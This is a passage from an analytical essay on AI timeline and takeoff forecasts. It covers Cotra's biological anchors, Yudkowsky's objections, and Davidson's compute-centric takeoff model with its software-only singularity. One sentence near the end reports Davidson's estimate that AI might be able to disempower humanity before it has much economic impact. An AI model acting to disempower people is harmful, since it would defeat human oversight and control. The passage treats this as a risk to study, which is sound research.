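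Another question from the same comment seems to me the most damaging. Why compare the size of a brain with the size of a network, instead of a brain's learning with a network's training? Cotra's figure for lifetime learning is 10²⁴ FLOP. Even a penalty of five orders of magnitude, the whole span of the table, raises that only to 10²⁹ FLOP, which a developer in the earlier worked example could afford by about 2030. Cotra instead applied the comparison to running the network and estimated training separately, which put the medium-horizon anchor at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and the crossing year at 2044. The table gives no reason to prefer either use of the comparison, so although it makes the brain a better guide than the Moon, it can't date AI to a particular decade.

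### The compute needs of an unknown method

Yudkowsky split the question of when AGI will arrive into three unknowns: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Of these, only available computing power has a graph. He illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, you couldn't predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum.

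Cotra did include a term for better algorithms, with the compute requirement halving every two or three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to the period from 2006 to 2021, where it implies a gain of about 50-fold. Anyone with 50 times the compute should then be able to reproduce the AI of 2021 using 2006 techniques, and to reach professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the compute used by AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. He found this absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

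The best evidence on this point came from chess, in a comment by Christiano that Alexander reproduces. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on compute. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won for far less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard of play, but software mattered much more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs can't reach it on any realistic amount of hardware.

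Another commenter, Mark Xu, offered the explanation that each algorithm has a range within which extra compute helps, that returns fall steeply beyond it, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. If he is right, a halving time makes sense only for tasks that current methods could do with enough compute, because other tasks have no compute requirement to halve. Cotra's calculation therefore depends on whether the networks of 2020 would have kept improving up to brain size.

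Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, defended compute as the main guide anyway. He argued that the compute used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour by only a few, and that researchers tend to find new methods once they have the hardware to try them. Alexander's second assumption comes from this argument. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, said the argument requires researchers to find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after that compute becomes available, and the relationship between compute and performance to stay smooth across very different algorithms. She found the smoothness suspicious. Shulman granted that the historical record can't separate the effects of labour and compute if the two rise together, so he relied on experiments such as the chess ones.

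Shulman makes a reasonable case for putting compute at the centre of a forecast, but his argument doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint that the starting requirement is a guess.

### A limit or a best guess

Karnofsky's main defence was that the forecast is a soft upper limit on the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra describes, but argued that once they could afford it, they would either do it or have found something cheaper.

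This works only if brute force would succeed. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He suspected that a network built like GPT-3 and scaled up to brain size would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design, with decades of further work on it, probably would succeed. They disagreed here about a matter of fact, and nobody could settle it in 2021. (Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of the assumptions contemporaries challenged had held up, although the date had not.)

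Yudkowsky had his OpenPhil character raise a related objection. The character argued that Cotra's forecast is an informative upper limit if her method of building AI would work, and that Yudkowsky has no obvious ground for calling her dates too late if it wouldn't. Yudkowsky conceded that the objection was partly fair. He maintained that the biological estimate gives very little information about when AGI will arrive, and separately, based on his own views, that it will probably arrive sooner than Cotra forecast. He refused to name a year, but admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

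He expected an earlier date because knowledge accumulates. He pictured a scale running from the computation needed to repeat evolution down to the computation needed to run a single brain. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, had already moved AI about ten orders of magnitude down that scale, and he expected further discoveries to move it further. He offered this as a slightly better version of a bad argument, for people who insisted on using biology.

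Cotra also treated her result as a rough central estimate, which needs more justification than treating it as a limit would. She judged it unclear whether the reasons to expect a later date outweighed the reasons to expect an earlier one, so the estimate is right only if the influences she didn't measure happen to cancel out.

Karnofsky made a similar adjustment to his own figures. He said he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof. He could sympathise with estimates between 25% and 75%. For 2036 his range was 10% to 50%. Ranges this wide are a fair use of Cotra's work and were enough to justify paying attention to AI, but they are much less precise than a curve that crosses 50% in 2052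 appears to be.

### Earlier failures and the thirty-year habit

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried a similar calculation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated from a study of the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, and he projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. Yudkowsky notes that they reached it in 2008, when there was no human-level AI.

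Cotra thought Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a mind but overlooked the computation needed to train it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody in 1988 had reason to include training. Researchers could train networks only a few layers deep, and most AI programs were not trained in the modern sense. Moravec was competent but missed a change in method that he couldn't have foreseen, so a forecaster in 2020 might be missing another.

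That warning is serious, but it rests on only a few forecasts. Besides Moravec, Yudkowsky discusses Ray Kurzweil, who in 2001 expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2023, and an unnamed person on the internet who in about 2006 estimated evolution's total computation at around 10⁴³ operations. Kurzweil's date had not come when Yudkowsky wrote, and the unnamed person had said only that AGI wasn't coming soon, so Moravec's forecast is the only clear failure of the three. Moravec's date was also too early, while Yudkowsky accused Cotra of predicting too late a date.

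Karnofsky thought Moravec had done well for someone forecasting decades ahead, since most people in 1988 would have guessed that human-level AI was very far off. But you can only call Moravec's forecast close if you already have a view of when human-level AI will arrive, so it is poor evidence for Cotra's date.

The thirty-year rule is called Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's rounded median of 2050, published in 2020, fits it exactly, but Alexander points out that Moravec and Kurzweil were both looking 22 years ahead. The novelist Vernor Vinge said "within thirty years" in 1993, but he knew about Platt's law and may have been joking.

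Matthew Barnett tested the rule on past forecasts collected by AI Impacts. The trend line through all of them fits poorly. After he removed every forecast later than 2100, which he called arbitrary, the fit was tolerable and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Removing the most distant forecasts naturally brings the median closer to the present, so this is weak evidence for the rule.

Cotra's later revision is also evidence against the claim that her forecast followed Platt's law. If she had been always predicting AI 30 years away, she would have moved her estimate from 2050 to 2052 by 2022. Instead she moved it to 2040, which was 18 years away.

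Platt's law is a reason to check whether forecasters tune their inputs until the answer sounds respectable. Yudkowsky hinted that Cotra had tuned her rate of algorithmic progress this way, but he offered no evidence. In the earlier worked example, varying that rate across her whole range moves the date by only about four years.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

Cotra considered six anchors, but Yudkowsky didn't accept that their errors would cancel: "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you." He worried that the alternative calculations would make readers trust the report more than they should.

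Averaging helps when estimates miss in different directions. Suppose that training AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and six people working separately put the exponent at 28, 33, 31, 29, 32 and 28. They miss by nearly two orders of magnitude on average, but the mean of their answers is 30.2. Now suppose they all make the same wrong assumption about how AI will learn, which adds four to every exponent. The mean becomes 34.2, and the forecast is 12 to 16 years too late. Adding more forecasters with the same assumption won't correct this error. Nobody can detect it from how well the forecasters agree either, because the spread of their answers is unchanged.

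Cotra's six anchors all use the same trends in algorithms, hardware prices and spending, and five start from an estimate of the brain's computation. Alexander was uneasy that four of the six gave dates within 20 years of 2050. Much of that agreement comes from exponential growth, which turns huge differences in compute into modest differences in time. In the earlier worked example, the short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by seven orders of magnitude in compute but only 23 years in date.

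Cotra, though, treated the anchors as rival hypotheses and gave each a probability, rather than averaging their estimates. Similarly, someone who thinks a parcel is equally likely to come on Monday or Friday would keep both days in the forecast instead of predicting Wednesday. This method is sound if the weights are sensible and one of the hypotheses is near the truth. Yudkowsky's objection then becomes that the true hypothesis isn't among them, a problem that changing the weights can't fix.

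Dropping the most extreme anchors is still a useful test. The test here uses the anchors' medians and weights from the earlier table and treats each anchor's uncertainty as a bell curve with about two thirds of its probability within two orders of magnitude of the median. That width is an assumption for illustration, not Cotra's. Dropping an anchor raises the remaining weights in proportion, including the 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

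| Anchors included | Median requirement, in FLOP | Chance that 10²⁹ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 2 × 10³⁵ | 6% |
| Without lifetime | 5 × 10³⁵ | 3% |
| Without evolution | 7 × 10³⁴ | 7% |
| Without either | 1 × 10³⁵ | 3% |

Removing both extremes changes the median by less than a third of an order of magnitude, or about a year. But it halves the chance that 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough, the amount affordable by about 2030 in the earlier example. Cotra's own reweighting had a similar effect, and the table shows that the near-term change comes from losing the lifetime anchor. (Alexander gives the short-horizon anchor 20% and the long-horizon one 15%, the reverse of the earlier table. With his weights the medians are lower, but removing both extremes has almost the same effect.)

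Alexander ran a looser test with Cotra's spreadsheet. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight and the genome anchor less, cut maximum spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and assumed slower economic growth, slower hardware progress and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he considered a small change. Because faster algorithmic progress makes the date earlier and most of his other changes make it later, the result shows little about how much any one of them matters.

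Neither test can show that the method is sound. The medium-horizon anchor may be as far from the truth as the evolution anchor, and removing the evolution anchor wouldn't show this.

### Which objections concern takeoff

Yudkowsky's comparison with watts is an objection to the method, so it would apply equally to a biological forecast of 2030 or 2100, and to one that predicted a sudden takeoff. Moravec's failed forecast and Platt's law are reasons to distrust the dates. Someone could accept all three arguments and still expect AI to improve gradually.

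Suppose Xu is right that each method has a limited range, and that the next, still unknown algorithm arrives only after hardware has accumulated for years. Developers could then apply all of that hardware to the new algorithm at once, and AI might jump. Shulman's claim that methods follow closely behind hardware makes such a jump less likely. The argument over Cotra's dates therefore bears on the argument over takeoff. The chess results don't settle whether progress will be gradual, because they compare programs decades apart and don't show whether the improvement between them came in steps or smoothly.

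In his essay on bounding, Karnofsky guessed that narrow AI systems would prove useful first, attract money and generate data, and then slowly take on broader work until some combination of them could automate much of science. This gradualist picture is not part of Cotra's anchors model. He added it when he explained why her single enormous training run was unrealistic.

Takeoff speed comes up explicitly only once in Yudkowsky's essay. A character called Humbali tells him that if he might be wrong, he should expect the world to look more like Open Philanthropy's forecasts, with output doubling over four years before it doubles in one. Humbali argues this because he thinks a wider spread of dates is humbler. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a forecaster whose median for AGI is 50,000 years away. That forecast is much more spread out, but it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't come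 in the next thousand years, which few people would call humble. Doubting your own view doesn't oblige you to move towards any particular alternative.

Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy didn't argue like Humbali. He was thinking of a member of the effective altruism movement who had seemed puzzled, even offended, that he didn't shift his opinions towards Open Philanthropy's. This is one critic's anecdote, but it describes the kind of deference that the charge of crowding out depends on.

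He also recalled an exchange with Kurzweil that bears on takeoff speed. At a talk in about 2004, he asked why computer hardware would keep improving at the same pace for decades after machines matched people, when those machines could do the research themselves and think thousands of times faster. Kurzweil replied that their faster research was what would keep the trend going. Cotra's forecast stops at the first transformative system, so the problem of AI speeding up research affects it only through the work that weaker AI might do before then.

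## The 2023 compute-centric model of takeoff speed

Cotra's 2020 model leaves out how AI might speed up its own development. Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a model of this effect. His model starts from her estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI, then follows AI as it takes over more and more work, including the research that improves AI. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone could change the inputs and see how the forecast changed.

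Davidson's central estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. He expected AI to become far better than people at nearly everything within another year. The model is gradualist because it has no sudden jumps, even though its takeoff lasts only a few years.

### What the three years measure

In *Takeoff speeds report*, the main text of his study, Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast its effects grow. Even if AI could already do most jobs, for example, regulation might delay its economic effects for decades. He thinks the effects probably matter more, but he trusts his forecasts of abilities more, because effects also depend on laws, equipment and how hard it is for firms to fit AI into their work.

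His main measure of takeoff speed is the time from when AI could *readily automate* 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He defined the terms as follows:

- A cognitive task is any piece of work that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. When a plumber mends a leak, finding the fault and choosing what to do next are cognitive tasks, but turning the wrench isn't.
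- Each task counts in proportion to the wages people earned doing it in 2020. Wages are about half of the world's yearly output of roughly $100 trillion, so 20% of tasks is worth about $10 trillion a year.
- AI can do a task readily if firms could make the necessary changes within a year and would profit from them.
- AI can automate a task only if there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

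The three-year period starts when firms could hand over 20% of tasks to AI, whether or not they have done so. In a post that accompanied the report, Davidson guessed that actual use would take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, provided that AI did what its makers wanted. The three-year figure is therefore not a forecast of unemployment or economic growth.

### How the loop works

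Davidson measured training runs in *effective compute*, the FLOP that a developer would have needed to get the same result with the algorithms of 2020:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020

Cotra let these three quantities grow on fixed trends. In Davidson's model AI changes them, in a loop with four steps.

1. Investors pay for more chips, and developers use a larger share of the world's chips for the biggest training run.
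2. The run uses more effective compute, because it is larger and because chips and algorithms have improved.
3. The resulting AI can do a larger share of tasks, and developers can run more copies of it.
4. AI that does part of the research on chips and algorithms speeds up both. AI that does other work raises world output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips.

People drive this loop until AI does much of the work. Davidson assumed that investors and governments would at some point "wake up" to what AI could earn and expand AI as fast as they could. To estimate that speed, he looked at cases where demand did not limit growth, such as wartime munitions production and the chip manufacturer TSMC. He guessed that the world's supply of chips would grow at about 22% a year.

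The biggest training run could grow much faster than that, because in 2022 it used only a tiny fraction of the world's computing power. Davidson thought developers would still have room to raise their share by a factor of 10 to 1,000 when AI could perform 20% of tasks. One company might buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and train a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it. Scaling up early would leave less room for a sudden expansion later, though Davidson warned that it could also bring AGI closer. He described his investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

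### Research that gets harder, and tasks that hold it back

Growth economists often assume that ideas get harder to find, and Davidson used their standard model of this. In that model, each time the total research effort so far doubles, the technology doubles *r* times. A higher *r* means that the same growth in research effort improves the technology more.

Davidson put *r* at about 5.2 for chips. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on chip research grew at 5.4% a year, while the FLOP that a dollar bought on graphics chips grew at 28%. He estimated an *r* of about 2.5 for algorithms from progress in image recognition, then halved it to 1.25. This followed Cotra's argument that researchers make faster progress on a benchmark, where they get quick feedback, than on a system nobody has built.

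Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 1.7 times as much effort as the previous one if *r* is 1.25, and about 1.14 times as much if *r* is 5.2. Davidson also made *r* fall towards zero as a technology approaches its physical limits.

In the model, chip progress depends on all the research effort so far, so it responds slowly to changes in spending. If yearly spending starts to grow faster, more than ten years can pass before chips improve at the new rate. Developers can apply a better algorithm to existing chips at once, but a better chip has to be manufactured before they can use it.

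To describe research that people and AI share, Davidson used a *production function*, a formula that turns inputs into output. In its simplest form, for research on algorithms, it is:

research input = *L*¹⁻ᶠ × *C*ᶠ

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Research input depends only on *L* when *f* is 0 and only on *C* when *f* is 1. If AI does half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in *C* raises research input tenfold. If it does 90% of them, the same increase raises it about 63-fold. Davidson calculated that once AI had automated about a quarter of the tasks, it would begin to add more to the growth of research than extra human effort does. He starts measuring takeoff close to that point.

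This formula lets a huge amount of work on some tasks make up too easily for very little work on the others. A laboratory with a million AI programmers may still have to wait for one slow experiment. The full model therefore uses a function with a parameter, ρ, for how easily work on one task replaces work on another. A value of zero gives the formula above, and at lower values, tasks that get little work limit the total more. Davidson's central setting was −0.5.

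He applied the same kind of function to the whole economy, with physical capital such as buildings and machines doing half the tasks. Because AI cannot replace that half, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold (1 ÷ 0.5² = 4) until someone adds capital or better technology.

Research output can rise further, because people can move to whatever AI can't yet do. Suppose AI does unlimited work on the automated tasks, every researcher moves to the rest, and equipment is no constraint. With ρ at −0.5, research output is roughly twice its starting level when AI has automated 20% of tasks, eight times at 50%, and a thousand times at 90%. Unautomated tasks limit output at every stage, but most of the gain comes when few of them are left.

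### How far apart are 20% and 100%?

Davidson's median estimate was that AI able to do every cognitive task would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He set this at ten times Cotra's best-guess median for transformative AI because he thought full automation was harder. His *effective FLOP gap*, the ratio of that requirement to the one for AI able to do 20% of the tasks, was 10,000.

Davidson considered the gap the most important and uncertain input after the training requirement. He wouldn't have been surprised by a gap of one order of magnitude or of eight. Different kinds of evidence suggested different gap sizes, so he gave each kind a weight from 1 to 5.

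| Evidence | Gap it suggested, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in horizon length between tasks | More than 5 | 2 |
| Compute that AI needs in different fields | About 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Compute that AI needs to improve within one field | About 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | About 3, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
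| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

He also gave a weight of 5 to the ceiling set by the training requirement and 3 to the limits of existing AI. The largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the gap could not exceed about 12 orders of magnitude. AI was still far from doing 20% of tasks, which raised the starting point and reduced the maximum gap.

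Some of this evidence is rough, including the estimate from human brains. Based on studies, Davidson estimated that a 10% increase in brain size adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 such steps, or roughly 110 points. If a network ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train, that increase in compute would raise an AI's IQ from 45 to 155. His intuition was that the AI would go from being able to do under 20% of tasks to nearly all of them.

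But AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others, so it might automate 20% of tasks long before it could do the hardest. Even a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Comparisons between brains ignore this unevenness, so Davidson's best guess for the gap was larger than those comparisons alone would suggest. His extrapolations of language models also supported a larger gap, since the easiest benchmarks needed four or five orders of magnitude less training compute than the hardest.

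The difficulty of partial automation narrows the gap again. Davidson imagined an economy with 100 small tasks, in which every job needs 90 of them and AI is useless in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the tasks one at a time in random order, it does almost nothing useful for a long while and then takes over most jobs at nearly the same time.

Yudkowsky's side used the comparison between chimpanzees and humans to argue for a jump. In Davidson's model, the same comparison is evidence that the gap is small, which leads to a fast takeoff without any jump.

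### Crossing a 10,000-fold gap

The length of takeoff is the size of the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it. The central estimate of the gap is 4 orders of magnitude.

Davidson first made the calculation with Cotra's fixed trends, which leave out feedback from AI. In those trends, effective compute grows about 2.3-fold a year at first, then about 1.8-fold once spending reaches her ceiling. For the period between 20% and 100% of tasks, Davidson thought rising investment and AI's own contribution would probably push growth above fivefold a year, and possibly as high as 100-fold.

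| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends, spending at its ceiling | 1.8-fold | 0.26 | 15 |
| Cotra's trends, spending still rising | 2.3-fold | 0.36 | 11 |
| Feedback, low end of Davidson's range | 5-fold | 0.70 | 5.7 |
| Growth that gives a three-year takeoff | 22-fold | 1.33 | 3 |
| Feedback, high end of Davidson's range | 100-fold | 2 | 2 |

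Growth in a feedback loop speeds up, however. To use invented figures, suppose effective compute grows 6-fold in the first year, 20-fold in the second and 85-fold in the third. The total is 10,200-fold, enough to cross the gap, but the total after two years is only 120-fold. Nearly half of the gap, in orders of magnitude, closes in the last year. Takeoff shortens because the AI that developers gain from crossing each part of the gap helps them cross the next part faster.

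Davidson also ran the full simulation with and without AI's contribution to the economy and research. The results, in years from 20% to 100% of tasks, were:

| Scenario | With AI automation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
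| Medium timelines, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 |

Across all the runs, *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. The medium scenario's five-year figure differs from Davidson's three-year figure because the first comes from a single run with one set of inputs and the second is his overall judgement.

Without automation, takeoff takes longer in the short scenario than in the medium one, which looks odd but is probably due to a shortage of chips. If AGI takes little compute to train, it arrives when the world has too few chips to run AI in place of every worker. When Davidson counted only research tasks, which involve far fewer workers, takeoff without automation took 8.8 years in the short scenario and 12.5 in the medium one.

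### The spread of results

The model has 16 main inputs and about 50 minor ones. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 10,000 sets of values from the ranges Davidson considered plausible and running the model on each. Davidson then adjusted the results by judgement, because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress and some obstacles to building and using AI.

Davidson estimated that, if progress is continuous, takeoff has about a 15% chance of lasting less than a year and about a 60% chance of lasting less than five years. He called these probabilities "not robust", meaning that further evidence could easily change them a lot.

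The simulations also gave the probability that takeoff would be slow by each version of Christiano's test.

| Median requirement for full automation | Four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling | Eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| About 10³⁶ FLOP | 74% | 47% |
| About 10³¹ FLOP | 49% | 32% |

With Davidson's median requirement, takeoff was probably slow by the first test and slightly more likely to be fast than slow by the second. With the lower requirement, it was more likely to be fast by both tests. These results do not support treating Open Philanthropy's takeoff model as reassurance that there would be plenty of time.

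The amount of compute needed to train AGI affects the length of takeoff more than any other input. If AGI needs relatively little, AI that can do 20% of tasks can't need far less, because it must still need much more than existing AI. Davidson's best guess for the gap between the two was two to three orders of magnitude if AGI needs 10³⁰ FLOP, and five to six if it needs 10³⁸ or more. He found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff of more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

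Early arrival and fast takeoff therefore tend to go together when the difficulty of AGI varies. If the difficulty stays the same, faster takeoff tends to go with later arrival. A wider gap means that AI can do 20% of tasks sooner, so it starts helping with research sooner and AGI arrives earlier. When Davidson held the difficulty fixed and shortened takeoff by two years, AGI arrived three years later.

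Raising *r*, the returns to research, from 1.25 to 2.5 for algorithms also makes takeoff faster and brings AGI forward by about three years. Two other inputs can prevent the acceleration altogether if they are extreme enough: ρ, which controls how much unautomated tasks hold back the rest, and the parallelisation penalty, which controls how much researchers get in one another's way. With this many adjustable inputs, a modeller could unintentionally steer the result towards a respectable answer, and the spread of the 10,000 runs would not show this.

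### From full automation to superhuman AI

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that has just trained AGI can run many copies. In Davidson's example, training takes 10³² effective FLOP over four months, and a tenth of that computing power could then run 100 million AI researchers, each as productive as a person.

Davidson guessed that 20,000 good researchers were doubling the efficiency of algorithms about every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He assumed that by the time of AGI, a doubling would be 100 times harder and take 4 million researcher-years. 100 million AI researchers would finish that work in about two weeks, although Davidson gave the figure as about a month. He considered the inputs conservative, but the calculation leaves out the time that experiments take.

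What happens next depends on *r*. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total research effort so far. If *r* is above 1, their work more than doubles the efficiency of the algorithms, so the same chips can now run more than 2,000 researchers. The next doubling of total effort takes twice as much work, but there are more than twice as many researchers, so it takes less than a year. Progress then keeps speeding up with no new chips, which Davidson called a software-only singularity. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

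The data on image recognition gave an *r* of 2.9 for the efficiency of running AI. Davidson lowered this to about 1.1. The largest cut, about a third, was for returns falling as algorithms approach their limits. He also allowed for research effort having grown faster than his data showed, and for a one-off gain when researchers first had reason to care about efficiency. Because 1.1 is very close to the threshold, he gave efficiency gains alone about a 50% chance of producing a singularity. He raised this to 85% because AI researchers would also make their successors more capable, then lowered it to 65% because slow experiments and other bottlenecks might hold them back. His median guess was that a singularity, if it happened, would improve AI's output by a factor of 100 to 1,000 before slowing down.

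With an *r* of 1.1, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before. If the first takes a month, eight of them take about six and a half months and improve the algorithms 256-fold. That fits Davidson's estimate of less than a year from AGI to superhuman AI, which he made on the assumption that nobody chooses to slow down. ("Which we definitely should!" he added.)

The same arithmetic led Davidson to the unexpected conclusion that an abrupt takeoff would probably need a quick transition *to* AGI, rather than come purely from self-improvement afterwards. As long as research gets harder at all, each doubling takes at least half as long as the previous one, so progress after AGI accelerates smoothly. But if AI's output took a year to double just before AGI and a week just after, the pace would rise 52-fold.

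### Continuity without slowness

Davidson accepted Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will come first and will itself transform the world, but he thought it showed only that takeoff would be continuous. The slightly worse version could still come a year earlier or a second earlier. AI could pass through every intermediate level in a month, and the world would still go almost straight from doubling its output in 24 years to doubling it in one.

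Davidson's model can't produce a true jump in ability because he placed every task on a single scale of effective compute and drew a smooth curve through them. Each tenfold increase in compute adds more tasks than the one before. The whole curve depends on the gap between the compute needed for 20% of tasks and the compute needed for 100%. With the central gap of four orders of magnitude, AI goes from about 1% of tasks to 20% over two orders of magnitude, then to 100% over the next four. A narrower gap makes the curve steeper but still smooth.

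Davidson estimated the chance of a discontinuous jump to AGI separately. AI Impacts had examined 38 technological trends and found large discontinuities in 20 of them, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Davidson started from about 50%, divided by four because AI Impacts had searched for trends with discontinuities, and divided by four again because AGI is a broad ability, AI had been improving steadily, and a jump need not come just before AGI. This gave about 3%, which he doubled to 6% because of an argument from Nate Soares.

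The 6% depends heavily on those two divisions, and neither is based on data. If Davidson had divided by two each time, the same procedure would have given 25%. The 6% is a reasonable statement of his opinion, but it gives someone who starts with a different opinion little reason to change it.

### Arguments for a later or slower takeoff

One reviewer studied the model at length and gave five independent arguments for later dates, which Davidson encouraged him to publish. One concerned the parallelisation penalty. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies their useful effort by 2 to the power of this parameter, so twice as many people do about 1.6 times as much at 0.7, but only 1.07 times as much at 0.1. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, lowering the parameter from 0.7 to 0.1 delays the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to about 2045.

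The penalty matters much more once AI does the research, even though five years may seem little for such a drastic change. A workforce 100 million times larger does about 400,000 times as much research at a value of 0.7 but only about six times as much at 0.1, so a low enough value removes the acceleration.

Past progress limits the force of this objection. As *Takeoff speeds report* explains, historical data fix only the product of *r* and the parallelisation parameter. Given how fast chips and algorithms improved, anyone who thinks researchers get in one another's way more must also conclude that their useful effort was worth more. The two changes cancel out if effort grows at a constant rate. A surge of research would still take longer to show results, which slows takeoff.

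Davidson himself answered several other objections, including that people have already automated most of the tasks of 1700 without an economic explosion. He replied that the speed of automation matters. In the growth models he used, automating 90% of tasks raises output per person at least tenfold, which is about 1% growth a year if spread over 300 years but more than 20% a year if spread over ten. He also expected AI to automate every task eventually, so that no tasks left to people would hold growth back.

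Another objection is that the economy will invent new kinds of work that AI can't do. Davidson thought this had some force. He answered it by treating the new work as extra demand for old tasks that AI hasn't yet automated, and lowering ρ to match. He admitted that a fixed list of tasks was misleading and might cause other problems, and that AI's share of cognitive tasks would be very hard to measure. He said a sceptic could treat that share as an arbitrary scale running from current AI to AGI. The calculation still works on such a scale, but the "20%" in the headline result becomes much harder to check against events.

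Some of his simplifications instead make the predicted takeoff too slow. The model leaves out AI's effect on general technology, the robots that AI might design, and any sudden increase in research budgets once investors recognize AI's potential.

### Objections from people who expect a jump

Davidson thanked Yudkowsky and Soares, among many others, for comments on the report, so the leading critics of gradualism had a chance to object before it was finished. He also replied to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's most detailed essay on the subject. Davidson thought the essay gave reasons to expect accelerating progress but no numbers to distinguish a takeoff of weeks from one of years. He saw his own model as a way to quantify the same considerations.

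The closest he found to an argument for extreme speed was Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium. In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each generation of neutrons is slightly smaller than the last, the reaction dies out. In Yudkowsky's example, each generation was just 1.0006 times as large as the last, yet the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. AI that barely helps with research might similarly cross some threshold and begin to double its abilities every few hours.

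Davidson replied that the comparison shows such a transition is logically possible, and that someone would have to show why AI resembles uranium in this respect. His own model has a similar threshold, at an *r* of 1. Crossing it makes each doubling only slightly shorter than the last, so in this model a threshold alone isn't enough to produce an explosion within hours.

Soares returned to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Davidson considered a version of the argument that avoids Christiano's reply that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science. In this version, evolution selects animals only for speed and produces cheetahs and falcons, then accidentally produces humans, who run slowly but go on to build cars and rockets. The jump occurs in the ability that evolution was selecting for. Davidson thought he was two or three times as likely to see something like this if a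 new technique could suddenly transform AI as he would be if none could. He raised his estimate of that possibility only a little, though, because the scenario is imaginary, it would be a single case, and AI research differs from evolution.

Davidson also suggested treating the argument as evidence for a very small FLOP gap, but this misses part of the objection. A new method might need less compute than existing ones and could appear at any point on the curve, including well before developers reached 10³² FLOP. Davidson said his main aim was to explore a compute-centric approach without large discontinuities. People who expect a new method to replace current ones can therefore reject the model's premise without disputing its inputs, and the three-year estimate is not evidence against their view.

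The model won respect from people who worried about short takeoffs. A later review attached to Davidson's post calls it "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". Davidson also gave some weight to a future like the one Yudkowsky describes, in which AI has little visible effect on the economy before it is too late. He estimated about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy, the equivalent of automating about 6% of cognitive tasks.

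## Reports based on economic history and past technologies

Davidson's three-year estimate is of little use to someone who doubts that compute determines what AI can do. Before making it, he and his colleague David Roodman had each tried forecasting from the record of past technologies and economic growth, without modeling how developers train AI. Psychologists call this an *outside view*, a forecast based on how often similar things have happened before rather than on the particulars of the case. AI Impacts took the same approach when it looked for sudden jumps in past technologies, and its study bears most directly on takeoff.

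### The chance of AGI after 64 years without it

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should assign in 2021 to AGI being built by the end of 2036, the year Karnofsky had used in 2016.

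He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. You begin as if you had already seen one success and one failure. After 64 real failures, you have one success in 66 observations, so the chance for the next year is 1/66. The chance of at least one success in the next 16 years is about 20%.

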